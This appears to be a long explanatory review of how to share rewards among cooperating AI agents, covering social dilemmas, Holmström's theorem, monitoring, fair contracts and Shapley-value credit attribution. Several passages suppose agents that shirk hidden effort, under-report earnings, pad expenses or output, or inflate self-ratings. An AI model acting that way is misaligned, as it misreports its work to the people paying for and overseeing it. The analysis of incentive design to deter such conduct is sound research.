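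With n agents there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions, because each agent faces 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others' choices. Three agents produce 12 conditions, ten produce 5,120 and seventeen produce more than a million. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues solved an eight-player game in 0.02 seconds and a seventeen-player game in 86 seconds, and each extra player roughly tripled the time. At that rate, 25 players would take about a week. Getting the payoffs would probably become impractical before then, since the program needs everyone's payoff under every combination of choices. With ten agents, someone would have to measure or estimate payoffs for 1,024 combinations. If each agent's choice has the same effect whatever the others do, as in the worked examples, one condition per agent is enough.

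The program also doesn't account for fairness. Willis and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns one player 9 and the other 3. The smallest transfer that works leaves both with 6, and the first player may reasonably object. But if the first player kept more, it would gain by defecting. Willis and colleagues suggest a neutral "lawyer" who collects any reward not needed as an incentive and divides it in a prearranged way among the players who cooperated. In their example, the incentives alone leave the players with 6 and 2, and the lawyer gives each of them 2 of the remaining 4 points. The first player then gets 8 and isn't tempted to defect, because a defector gets nothing from the lawyer.

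### When a larger team makes cooperation harder

To study team size, Willis and colleagues built games from graphs, in which a link between two agents means that the actions of one affect the other. The table shows the largest proportion of its own reward that each agent can keep for cooperation to be worthwhile. As in the previous examples, defecting earns an agent 1 and cooperating provides 3 to others.

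| Who benefits when an agent cooperates | Transfers | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teammates equally | Equal or unequal | 60% | 25% | 2.9% |
| One neighbour | Equal | 60% | 25% | 2.9% |
| One neighbour | Unequal | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When the benefit of an agent's cooperation spreads over the whole team, each teammate gets a smaller share of it as the team grows and has less to offer in return. Agents must then give up nearly all of their own reward to make defecting unattractive. When the benefit goes to one neighbour, that neighbour can give enough in return on its own, whatever the size of the team. The result is similar when agents are arranged in a circle and each affects all the others, but the effect halves with each step. Agents then need to give reward only to their two nearest neighbours, and the proportion they can keep never falls below 3/7 (about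 43%).

A single well-connected agent can make cooperation harder for the whole team. In Willis and colleagues' tycoon game, one agent interacts with all the others, who interact only with it. The tycoon has to give each partner a reason to cooperate, so with nine partners it can keep only 25% of its reward, the same share as an agent in a fully mixed team of ten. An AI agent that coordinates many sub-agents could be in a similar position.

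In the public goods game, the self-interest level is the multiplier divided by the number of players, so looking at headcount alone is misleading. With a multiplier of 1.5, the level falls from 50% for three players to 15% for ten. Raising the multiplier to 5 for ten players would bring the level back to 50%, because each contributed point would return half a point to everyone.

### Games played over many steps

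Most real tasks don't consist of a single choice between cooperating and defecting. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the symmetrical level for games that last 2,000 steps, in which nobody can list all the possible strategies. They used small neural networks that learned by trial and error, with no language model involved, and three games from a test collection called Melting Pot:

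- **Commons Harvest.** Seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly as a patch empties and never grow back once it is bare.
- **Clean Up.** Seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river.
- **Externality Mushrooms.** Five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that reward others too.

The researchers first trained the agents to pursue their own rewards, adding players one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. The researchers then made the agents share more and more of their reward, training them further at each stage. They started from selfish agents because, if these learned to cooperate at a given s, the transfer was probably large enough to get an already selfish team to cooperate. They estimated the level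 as the largest s at which the team's total was not statistically worse than the best total at any s. They repeated the procedure five times with different random starting points.

| Proportion kept | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, mean team reward | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Clean Up, mean team reward | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Agents had to give away roughly 70% to 75% of what they earned, less than the 86% that equal sharing among seven would require. At s = 0.25, an agent keeps 25% of its own reward and receives 12.5% of each teammate's, so an apple it picks is worth twice as much to it as one a teammate picks.

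The Commons Harvest estimate is firmer than the Clean Up one, because the total nearly doubled between 0.33 and 0.29. In Clean Up, the result at 0.29 was worse than the best result, with a p-value of 0.06. The researchers had set their significance threshold at 0.1, and the more common threshold of 0.05 would have moved the estimate up to 0.29. Both estimates also depend on how well the agents learned. Even the best teams in Commons Harvest collected fewer apples than one agent trained alone. With rewards shared equally, all seven agents would have earned more if one had harvested while the other six stayed out of its way.

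When new teams were trained without the gradual stages, agents at the estimated self-interest level did better than agents with a fully shared reward, and agents that kept all their own reward failed to cooperate. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger personal stake makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its own actions led to reward. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, found something similar in a much shorter version of Clean Up. When all seven agents learned from the team's summed reward, only two learned to harvest. Under a different objective that favours equal outcomes, teams did best when agents gave each teammate's results 70% of the weight of their own, and worst when they weighted everyone equally. Xu and colleagues changed what the agents were trained to value and moved no reward between them, so the 70%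 is not a self-interest level.

Transfers also changed how agents divided the work. Before training with transfers, three agents in one Clean Up team cleaned the river at the start of the game and stopped when apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full time, picked no apples and got its reward from a share of the others' harvest. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, consider this kind of specialisation unfair because the cleaners never earn reward from the task itself. The objection seems weaker when the transfer is binding and made in real money, since the cleaner gets paid.

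Externality Mushrooms was not a social dilemma. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the team's total, which was highest when one agent behaved selfishly. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does well in the long run by eating the kind that benefits everyone. Agents that started with all five players present did not discover this and earned little. A designer who saw only their low scores might have blamed free-riding and added transfers, when the agents needed better training.

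### What the calculation takes for granted

Both self-interest levels assume that the designer knows the payoffs and that agents maximise their own. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the levels unchanged, but Han and colleagues found that language models can behave differently when the numbers change. A transfer that works in theory therefore still needs testing with the real agents.

The method also assumes that more cooperation is always better for the team, which isn't true if, say, a program needs two reviewers and a third would waste money. Willis and colleagues analyse a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal transfers can't solve it, because they give identical agents identical incentives and so don't determine which one should not cooperate. Unequal transfers can solve it if the players choose that agent in advance, but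 the proportion that every player can keep falls to 3/11.

Agents must also be willing to sign the transfer agreement. In the game of Chicken, an agent that expects its opponent to cooperate anyway can earn 4 by defecting but only 3 under the agreement, so it has no reason to sign. Once agents have signed, something must hold them to the agreement.

Finally, the rewards must be visible and in a currency that all the agents value equally. Agents can sometimes learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent saw the others' actions but not their rewards. It learned to predict its own reward and used that prediction to estimate how well the others were doing. Agents trained to care about these estimates learned to cooperate in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest, although in Commons Harvest access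 to the true rewards gave the highest total. But these experiments involved no transfers. To collect a quarter of a teammate's earnings, an agent or its owner needs to know what the teammate actually earned, and a teammate that can under-report its income can keep more than it agreed to.

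## What dividing a fixed reward cannot do when effort is hidden

Transfers can fail even if every agent reports its income honestly, because an agent may bear costs that nobody else can see. Suppose four agents with different owners build a piece of software. Each agent that works carefully adds 12 to the customer's payment and bears a cost of 4. If all four work carefully, the customer pays 48 and the team gains 32 after costs. The team sees only the total payment, so it can't base anyone's share on who worked carefully.

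An agent that works adds 12 to the reward and receives only its share of that 12. Since working takes effort worth 4, it is worthwhile only if the agent's share is at least one third. Four such shares would add up to four thirds of the reward, which is more than there is to divide. If each agent gets a quarter and all four work, each receives 12 and nets 8 after effort. An agent that shirks alone gets a quarter of the remaining 36, which is 9. The best the team can do with fixed percentages is to give three agents a third each and leave out the fourth, for a total gain of 24 (36 − 12).

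More elaborate rules, such as ones with tiers or bonuses, don't help if the shares must always add up to what the customer paid. To keep an agent working, its share must fall by at least 4 when the payment drops from 48 to 36. Nobody knows who caused the drop, so each of the four agents' shares must fall by at least 4, or at least 16 in total. But the payment has fallen by only 12, so at least one agent loses less than 4 and would gain by shirking.

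### Holmström's theorem

Holmstrom proved a general version of this in 1982. There are at least two agents, and each chooses how much effort to make. The reward x depends only on their efforts, without any luck. It rises smoothly with each agent's effort, and extra effort never becomes more productive as the agents do more. Effort has a smoothly rising cost, and each agent cares only about its money minus that cost. A sharing rule gives agent i an amount sᵢ(x) that depends only on the total reward. The amount can be negative, but the budget must balance at every level of reward:

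Σ sᵢ(x) = x for all x.

Efforts are efficient if they maximize the reward minus everyone's costs. By the theorem, if efficiency requires some effort from every agent, no balanced sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice.

For smooth rules, the proof is short. At the efficient level, an agent's last bit of effort adds exactly as much to the reward as it costs the agent. The agent will make that effort only if it receives everything the effort adds, so the amount it receives must rise by 1 when the reward rises by 1. This holds for all n agents, so the total they receive must rise by n, but with a balanced budget that total rises by only 1.

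That argument does not cover rules with sudden jumps in pay, so the full proof uses the reasoning from the four-agent example. Near the efficient level, an agent who causes a small shortfall ε in the reward saves roughly ε in effort. Any of the n agents could have caused the shortfall, so each must lose about ε in pay to be deterred. Their total pay would have to fall by about nε, but the reward has fallen by only ε.

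The theorem is about effort that agents can adjust by small amounts. When each agent can only work or shirk, a balanced division sometimes succeeds, because the work may be worth much more than it costs. If working cost each of the four agents 3, quarter shares would be just enough. A designer can check whether a division is possible by dividing each agent's cost by the value its work adds, which gives the minimum share that agent needs, and then adding up these shares. If the sum is at most 1, the reward can motivate everyone. In Malenfant's game, where an agent incurs a cost to help its partner, the sum exceeds 1 once a query costs more than 0.15, because each of the two agents then needs more than half the reward.

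This slack disappears when agents can adjust their effort. Suppose each agent's effort a adds 12a to the reward and costs that agent 6a². With four agents, the efficient effort is 1 each, which produces a reward of 48 at a total cost of 24. An agent with a quarter share receives only 3 for each unit of effort, so it stops at a = 1/4, beyond which more effort would cost it more than it earns. The reward falls to 12, and the team's gain after costs falls from 24 to 10.5. A more elaborate rule doesn't help here either. Iwata shows in *Team production and constant share* that a team using the best constant percentages earns as much joint profit as it could under any balanced rule.

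The theorem also assumes that any agent could have caused the shortfall. If the four jobs added 9, 11, 13 and 15 to the payment, a payment short by exactly 11 would show which agent hadn't done its job. The team could fine that agent and give the money to the others, which would keep the budget balanced. But this fails if agents can do part of a job, because the agent whose job adds 15 could do it just badly enough to lose 11.

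### Why equal sharing worked before

Willis and colleagues' finding that equal sharing resolves a social dilemma is consistent with Holmström's theorem, because the agents in their games share rewards after subtracting costs. If the four software agents pooled their payoffs this way, an agent that worked would add 8 to the pool and get 2 back. When they pool only the customer's payment, an agent that works gets 3 back but bears the full cost of 4, so it loses 1.

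A team that can verify costs can therefore get around the theorem by paying everyone's expenses out of the reward first and splitting the rest. An agent that works then gets its 4 back and ends up with 2 more than if it had shirked. Computing bills suit this arrangement because a cloud provider issues them. But an agent could still pad its expenses. If it shirks and submits a false bill for 4, it gets 4 from the reward and loses only 1 from its share of the remainder. Even a genuine bill shows only that the agent used computing time, not that it used the time on the team's job. Turning down other work is also a cost, but nobody issues a bill for it.

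### Monitoring

If the team could see who had worked, it could pay 12 to each agent that worked and nothing to any that shirked. These payments always add up to the reward, and an agent nets 8 by working and 0 by shirking.

Even a poor monitor can be enough to deter shirking. Suppose it flags 60% of shirkers and wrongly flags 40% of agents that worked. The team splits the payment equally, and each flagged agent then pays a fine F to the other three. Working lowers an agent's chance of a fine by 20 percentage points, so it lowers the expected fine by 0.2F. Without fines, an agent gains 1 by shirking (9 instead of 8), so any fine above 5 makes working the better choice when the others work. The fines stay within the team, and if every agent works, each receives as much in fines as it pays, on average.

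*How to share it out* (2017) proves that, when effort is adjustable, a rule can always distribute the whole output and still lead to efficient effort. The rule bases pay partly on a ranking of the members' efforts, as in a contest. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) suggests another contest for some cases, in which the whole output goes to the member whose observed effort came closest to the efficient level.

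Both the fines and the contests make pay depend heavily on luck. In the example above, an agent that always works still pays a fine on 40% of tasks. That might bother an owner with a single agent, though perhaps not one with many agents on many tasks. The fines must also be larger if the monitor is worse. If working lowered the chance of a flag by only 1 percentage point, the fine would have to exceed 100, more than twice what the customer pays.

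### An owner who keeps the remainder

Without a monitor, the team can bring in someone who does none of the work and takes whatever the agents don't receive. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) shows how this works when pay has a fixed part and a part that depends on output. The firm can promise its workers shares that total more than 100% of output, then recover the money through fixed charges. Effort is then efficient as long as output contains no random noise.

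In the four-agent example, the owner could promise each agent half of the customer's payment minus a fixed charge of 14.

| Customer pays | Each agent receives | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 8 |
| 36 | 4 | 20 |

An agent that works nets 6, and one that shirks alone nets 4, so all four working is an equilibrium. But the owner earns 12 more if one of them fails. A different contract can reduce this temptation but not remove it, because the agents must together lose at least 16 when the payment falls by 12, which leaves the owner with a gain of at least 4. This is a serious problem if the owner also supplies the agents' tools or writes their prompts and could secretly make a job fail. The fixed charge is also a problem, because if two agents shirked and the customer paid 24, each agent would owe the owner 2.

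### Paying only for complete success

Holmstrom's other remedy is a group penalty. Each software agent receives 12 if the customer's payment reaches 48, and nobody receives anything otherwise. When the other three work, an agent nets 8 by working and 0 by shirking, so everyone working is an equilibrium even without a monitor.

Everyone shirking is also an equilibrium. An agent that worked alone would spend 4 and bring in 12, but the team couldn't keep the 12, so the agent would lose 4. An agent would also lose by working if even one teammate shirked, so the scheme works only if each agent expects all the others to work. Tests with scripted teammates that always do their part wouldn't reveal this problem.

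The penalty also applies when an agent works carefully and fails. If careful work succeeds only 75% of the time, all four jobs succeed about 32% of the time. An agent that works then receives 3.8 on average, which is less than its cost of 4. In this example, each agent must be at least 76% reliable for the scheme to work.

The penalty is also hard to carry out. Suppose one agent shirks and the customer pays 36. The agreement requires the team to give up the money, but by then all four would rather split it and take 9 each. An agent that expects this will shirk, because it gets 9 from shirking and 8 from working, just as it would under equal sharing. Rasmusen describes the usual solution, which is to promise the money to an outsider who will insist on receiving it, but points out that the outsider then profits when the team fails. Here, the outsider could pay one agent 9 to shirk and keep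 the other 27.

Rasmusen also found an exception to the theorem. If agents dislike risk, a team can deter shirking by gambling with the reward after a shortfall, while keeping all the money within the team. In what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, one agent chosen at random takes everything and the others lose as much as they can afford. If any balanced contract can deter shirking, this one can, because it exposes a would-be shirker to the most risk. The draw must be immediate, because everyone would prefer to cancel the gamble before the draw, and the winner will refuse to cancel it afterwards. An agent that cares only about its average payoff would still shirk in the four-agent example, because a one-in-four chance of 36 is worth 9. A designer would need evidence that a language model dislikes risk before relying on such a contract.

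### MAC-SPGG and reward from outside

Outside money can also make the shares large enough. If a sponsor raised every payment by 40%, a quarter share of the extra 12 would rise from 3 to 4.2, and all four agents would work. The sponsor would pay 19.2 on top of the customer's 48.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, use this approach to train language models to work together. In their system, MAC-SPGG (Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game), the models take turns at the same problem. Each sees either the previous model's answer or all the earlier answers, and the last model's answer is the team's. Agent i's answer gets a score cᵢ and has a cost ℓᵢ, such as the tokens it used. The final answer's score is C, and the team succeeds if C reaches a threshold B. Agent i's reward is

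Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)·C + γ·(cᵢ/B)·C − P (if C < B).

The second term is an equal share of the final score, increased by a multiplier ρ. The third is a cooperation bonus for agents that score well individually, and P is a penalty that every agent receives if the team fails.

The 2025 version of *Everyone Contributes!* reports training with ρ = 1.8, γ = 1.5, B = 0.85 and P = 1.5. If three agents each score 0.9, each receives a share of 0.54 and a bonus of about 1.43, before costs, so the system hands out about 5.9 points for a final answer worth 0.9. If the team fails, the agents lose 4.5 points in total, and nobody receives them. A company that paid agents real money on these terms would need a large outside budget.

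Liang and colleagues claim that, if ρ, γ and P are large enough, the game has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team succeeds. In such an equilibrium, each agent makes its best choice whatever the earlier agents did, given that the later agents will do the same. This would improve on the group penalty, which has a second equilibrium where everyone shirks.

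This result depends mostly on the theorem's conditions, though. One of them requires ρ/n to exceed the cost of a small improvement in an agent's score, so an equal share of the enlarged reward must already be enough to make effort worthwhile. In the four-agent example, the multiplier would have to exceed four thirds, which is exactly the sum of the minimum shares. Once this condition holds and the threshold is 1 or less, the theorem's lower limit on the bonus is negative, so any positive bonus is enough. The claim that everyone contributes is also partly an assumption, since Liang and colleagues assume that a language model always produces an answer with some value.

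The game in the 2025 version's proof also differs somewhat from the real system. The proof adds up the agents' contributions, whereas the real system scores only the last answer. The proof also bases each bonus on the previous agent's score. According to the proof, every agent contributes the maximum, but when Liang and colleagues simulated three agents, the first contributed 0.267 and the other two contributed 1.

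The experiments combined three small models that are now dated: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and SmolLM2-1.7B. Training adjusted a small separate network for each model and left the model itself unchanged. Each network chose six settings, including the randomness and maximum length of the model's output. The networks learned on news summaries, which another model scored. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the mechanism off and on for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

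| Answers each agent saw | Team | MMLU, off | MMLU, on | GSM8K, off | GSM8K, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous one | Three different models | 72 | 78 | 79 | 93 |
| Previous one | Three copies of Qwen | 71 | 78 | 77 | 94 |
| All earlier ones | Three different models | 71 | 72 | 77 | 96 |
| All earlier ones | Three copies of Qwen | 68 | 80 | 74 | 95 |

The gains on GSM8K are 14 to 21 percentage points, but a single Qwen model scored 92% with a few worked examples in its prompt, so most of the gain came from recovering accuracy lost by chaining the models. The MMLU figures come from 100 questions, so each has a standard error of about 4 points. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best MAC-SPGG team solved 73.8% of the problems, against 72.6% for Llama alone with worked examples. The system used fewer tokens than the other multi-agent methods in the comparison.

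The order of the models mattered at least as much as the mechanism, which makes sense when only the last answer counts. With the smallest model last, teams scored between 44% and 56% on MMLU and between 61% and 72% on GSM8K. With Qwen last, they scored between 69% and 78% on MMLU and between 93% and 96% on GSM8K.

These results don't show that the reward prevented free-riding. The models never had the chance to save effort by shirking, and switching off the whole mechanism doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of better settings. A more informative test would train the same networks on the team's score alone and compare the results.

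### What fairness costs the owner

When the minimum shares add up to less than 1, an owner can motivate every agent and keep the rest, so the owner has no reason to want the project to fail. But paying each agent the minimum can look unfair. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2026) gives an example with two agents and a project that earns the owner 1 if it succeeds. Agent 1's effort raises the probability of success by 0.5 and agent 2's by 0.25. Effort costs each of them 0.05, and the owner sees only whether the project succeeded.

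Agent 1 needs a share of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and agent 2 needs 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Agent 1 contributes twice as much but gets half the share, because its effort has more effect on whether it gets paid, so a smaller share is enough to motivate it.

Chen and colleagues call a contract fair if no agent envies another's share. An agent envies another if it would be better off after the two swapped shares and everyone decided again whether to work. With shares of 0.1 and 0.2, agent 1 gains 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.025. After a swap, agent 2 would stop working, because 0.1 × 0.25 is less than 0.05. Agent 1 would still gain 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05, so it envies agent 2. Raising agent 1's share to 2/15, or about 0.133, lifts its gain to 0.05 and removes the envy.

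| Contract | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain | Owner's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum incentives | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 |
| No envy | 0.133 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Equal pay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |

Removing envy costs the owner about 5% of its revenue, and equal pay costs about 14%. In each row, the two agents' gains and the owner's revenue add up to 0.65, so fairness moves money from the owner to agent 1 without wasting any. But fairness can reduce the total gain if it changes whom the owner hires. Under equal pay, the owner earns 0.45, which it could also earn by hiring only agent 1 at a share of 0.1. If agent 2's costs were slightly higher, the owner would prefer to drop agent 2, and the total gain would fall to 0.45.

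Agent 1 still earns less than agent 2 under the no-envy contract, which many people would consider unfair. Chen and colleagues accept this because their definition requires only that no agent would gain by swapping. Dividing the reward by contribution would give agent 1 twice as much as agent 2.

Their main theorem gives a simple rule for finding the cheapest fair contract for a given team. It applies when an agent adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller one, a condition known as submodularity. The owner calculates a common minimum share L and pays each agent either L or the share it needs to work, whichever is larger. Let f(S) be the team's probability of success and f(S without i) the probability if agent i doesn't work. Then

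L = the largest value, over all agents i, of (i's minimum incentive share) × f(S without i)/f(S).

In the example, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.25/0.75 = 0.033 for agent 1 and 0.2 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.133 for agent 2, so L is 0.133. The formula follows from the swap. In a fair contract, an agent that swaps its larger share for a smaller one stops working. Its lower-paid teammate would then have a larger share of a less likely success, and L is just high enough to make the swap unattractive to that teammate. The rule also limits inequality, because no agent's share is more than double another's, leaving aside any one agent that could by itself achieve more than half of the team's probability of success.

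An owner may prefer equal pay because it is easier to explain. Chen and colleagues prove that the best no-envy contract earns at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract when the owner can choose a different team for each, so an owner who chooses equal pay gives up at most about 31% of the no-envy revenue. In the worst case, two agents add 0.445 and 0.555 to the probability of success and need shares of 0.137 and 0.308. The no-envy contract pays those shares and leaves the owner 0.555. Equal pay must give each agent 0.308, which leaves the owner 0.384, and hiring either agent alone would earn no more. If the best no-envy team has three or more agents, the factor is at most 24/17, or about 1.41.

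Choosing the team is harder than setting its shares. Chen and colleagues prove that finding the best fair contract is NP-hard even when the agents' contributions add up, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For that additive case, they give an efficient algorithm that comes as close to the best revenue as the owner wants. For submodular rewards in general, their algorithm guarantees about a quarter of the best revenue. Both algorithms require someone to measure what the agents would achieve in different combinations.

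## Measuring what each agent contributed

To divide a reward by contribution, someone has to work out what the team would have earned without some of its members. Suppose a team has a planner and two interchangeable coders, A and B. A customer will pay 12 for a program if the planner and at least one coder do their jobs, and nothing otherwise. The coalition value v(S) is the reward a group S could earn by itself. It is 12 for the planner with either coder or both, and 0 for every other group.

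### Counting activity and asking the agents

The easiest measures to compute ignore coalition values. A designer might count lines of code, messages or tokens and divide the reward in proportion. If the planner writes a 50-line design, A writes a 300-line program and B writes a 650-line program that does the same thing, the shares are 0.6, 3.6 and 7.8. The planner gets the least, although the customer would have paid nothing without it, and B earns more than twice as much as A for a longer program. Agents that expect this rule also have a reason to pad their work.

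Asking the agents to rate contributions takes little extra computation. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 models score one another's answers to 420 questions. Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did. The model listed first also scored 0.39 points higher when the order was fixed than when the order was shuffled and the names were hidden. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, paired 800 agents running Llama-3.3-70B, an old model, to make risky choices together. After each outcome, the agents rated their own responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. They claimed 0.031 more credit for successes than blame for failures, compared with 0.081 for people playing the same game.

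That bias is small, but each pair split its rewards equally regardless of the ratings, so no agent could gain by exaggerating. Basing rewards on self-ratings would give agents a reason to exaggerate. A designer who has to use ratings should at least discard self-ratings, hide names and shuffle the order.

### Leave-one-out contribution

An agent's leave-one-out contribution is the full team's reward minus the reward the team would earn without that agent. For the planner, this is 12 − 0 = 12. For each coder, it is 12 − 12 = 0, because the other coder could do the job. The coders get nothing, even though the team would earn no reward without at least one of them.

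These credits happen to add up to 12, but leave-one-out credits usually don't add up to the reward. If coder B leaves the team, the planner and A each have a leave-one-out contribution of 12, so the credits total 24 while the reward is 12. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives an example where the total is too low. Three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, and each gets zero credit because the other two would have been enough.

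Leave-one-out credits generally add up to more than the team's reward when agents need one another, and to less when they can replace one another. The excess is the problem behind Holmström's theorem, because leave-one-out pays each agent everything its work adds.

Scaling the credits so they add up to the reward helps in the two-agent team, where each agent would get 6. The interchangeable coders' credits stay at zero, and scaling can't divide anything among Jiang and colleagues' three agents.

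Leave-one-out is better at identifying the agents that a team can't do without. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it on teams of four to six agents, mostly running GPT-5.4, in four kinds of task: planning in Minecraft, office work, web research and programming. Leave-one-out found the key agents about as well as methods that try many combinations, at one-twelfth to one-half of the cost.

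### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages an agent's marginal contribution, the amount it adds when it joins, over every order in which the agents can join. Three agents can join in six orders. In each order, the agent that completes a working team adds 12.

| Order of arrival | Planner adds | Coder A adds | Coder B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, A, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Planner, B, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
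| A, planner, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, planner, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, planner | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, planner | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

For a team N of n agents, the formula for agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of agents in that group. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Coder A adds something only when S contains the planner alone, which happens in 1!·1!/3! = 1/6 of the orders, so A's value is 12/6 = 2.

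The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full team's reward (assuming that a team with no agents earns nothing).
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: an agent that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the customer pays separately for the program and its manual, dividing each payment and adding the shares gives the same result as dividing the total.

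Leave-one-out has the last three properties but not efficiency, so its credits may not add up to the team's reward. If the team is just the planner and coder A, the Shapley value gives each of them 6.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, recommend the Shapley value for dividing credit among language-model agents, partly because they believe it gives almost nothing to an agent that duplicates another's work. Leave-one-out does this, but the Shapley value gives the two coders 2 each. With k interchangeable coders, each gets 12/(k(k + 1)), which is 1 for three coders and about 0.1 for ten, so duplicates earn little only when there are many of them. Jiang and colleagues' three identical agents would each get a third of the 14 points.

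The properties also don't guarantee that everyone will want to stay in the team. The planner and one coder together receive 10, but the two of them could earn 12 without the rest of the team.

### Estimating what other teams would have earned

The formula assumes that every coalition's value is known, but the customer's payment shows only what the full team earned. The table shows how many runs each method takes to estimate the rest, counting the original run. The first three methods estimate leave-one-out contributions, and the next two estimate Shapley values.

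| Method | Runs for n agents | 3 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun without each agent in turn | n + 1 | 4 | 21 |
| Mask each agent's messages in turn | 1, plus n rescorings | 1, plus 3 | 1, plus 20 |
| Replay from each agent's first turn | 1, plus n partial runs | 1, plus 3 | 1, plus 20 |
| Rerun every possible team | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 | 1,048,575 |
| Sample 300 orders | At most 300n | 7 | 6,000 |
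| Ask a model to estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Language models give different results from one run to the next, so each configuration has to be run more than once. Lu and colleagues ran each one three times on each of 100 tasks. For a team of five, that comes to 9,300 runs for exact Shapley values and 1,800 for leave-one-out. This may be affordable when the goal is to improve a system that will run for months, but it makes no sense for dividing a single payment of 12 if each run costs even 1.

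Some of these runs are unnecessary. *HiveMind* (2025) skips teams that cannot function, which reduces the calculation for its seven agents from 128 groups to 49. In the planner example, only three of the seven groups could earn anything. *ADOPT* (2025), which improves the prompts in multi-step systems, estimates each step's value from configurations it has already run. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among one speaker's remarks in a conversation. It evaluates at most 200 groups of remarks, favouring very small and very large ones because they are the most informative, and estimates the Shapley values by weighted regression.

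Random sampling of orders is worthwhile only in larger teams. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few hundred orders are enough to rank agents reliably. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) tested sampling in a simulation of eight agents that used no language models. With 3,000 orders, every estimate was within 0.005 of the exact value. But the credits added up to only 0.224, so the average error of 0.003 was about a tenth of the average credit. Sampling also saved no computation, because eight agents can form only 256 groups.

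### How each method can mislead

The other agents would have acted differently if one of them had been absent, and each method handles this differently.

Rerunning the whole task without one agent lets the others adapt. A coder without a planner might write its own plan, and the planner's credit should then be lower. But removing an agent that coordinates the others can stop the whole system from running, in which case the coordinator gets credit for everything. A rerun also replaces the agents' original work with a new attempt. An agent that shirked the first time might work in the rerun and receive credit for it, so a scheme meant to discourage shirking should keep the original work wherever possible.

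Masking keeps the record of the original run but doesn't let the other agents adapt. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) hides one agent's messages in that record and credits the agent with the resulting fall in the score. If a coder has already copied the plan into its program, hiding the planner's messages may not change the score, so the planner gets no credit. Masking can also give an agent too much credit if the others could have done its work themselves. In a team of two, where one agent thinks and the other solves, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) avoids both problems by having the solver try the problem alone.

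Yang and colleagues propose a compromise, replaying from a fixed point, which keeps the record up to the removed agent's first turn and lets the remaining agents continue from there. This preserves some of the original work and takes less computation than a full rerun, but the agents still write everything after that point anew.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, instead replay the task from a single message. Their method, C3, replaces that message with others the same agent might have written and lets the team finish each time. The comparison is exact, apart from random variation, if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results and memory. A hidden change in an outside database would violate that condition. In a two-agent team running the small model Qwen3-4B, C3 ranked alternative messages using four continuations of each.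 These rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 continuations. The correlation between two sets of rankings from 16 continuations was only slightly higher, at 0.73, while a model trained to predict the values reached 0.29.

C3 suits training better than payment. It measures whether a message was better than the agent's usual work, so every agent's scores average zero, however good the agent is. Chen, Sun and colleagues criticise measuring contribution by removing agents because this captures the value of an agent's presence, but that value is closer to what someone dividing a reward wants to know.

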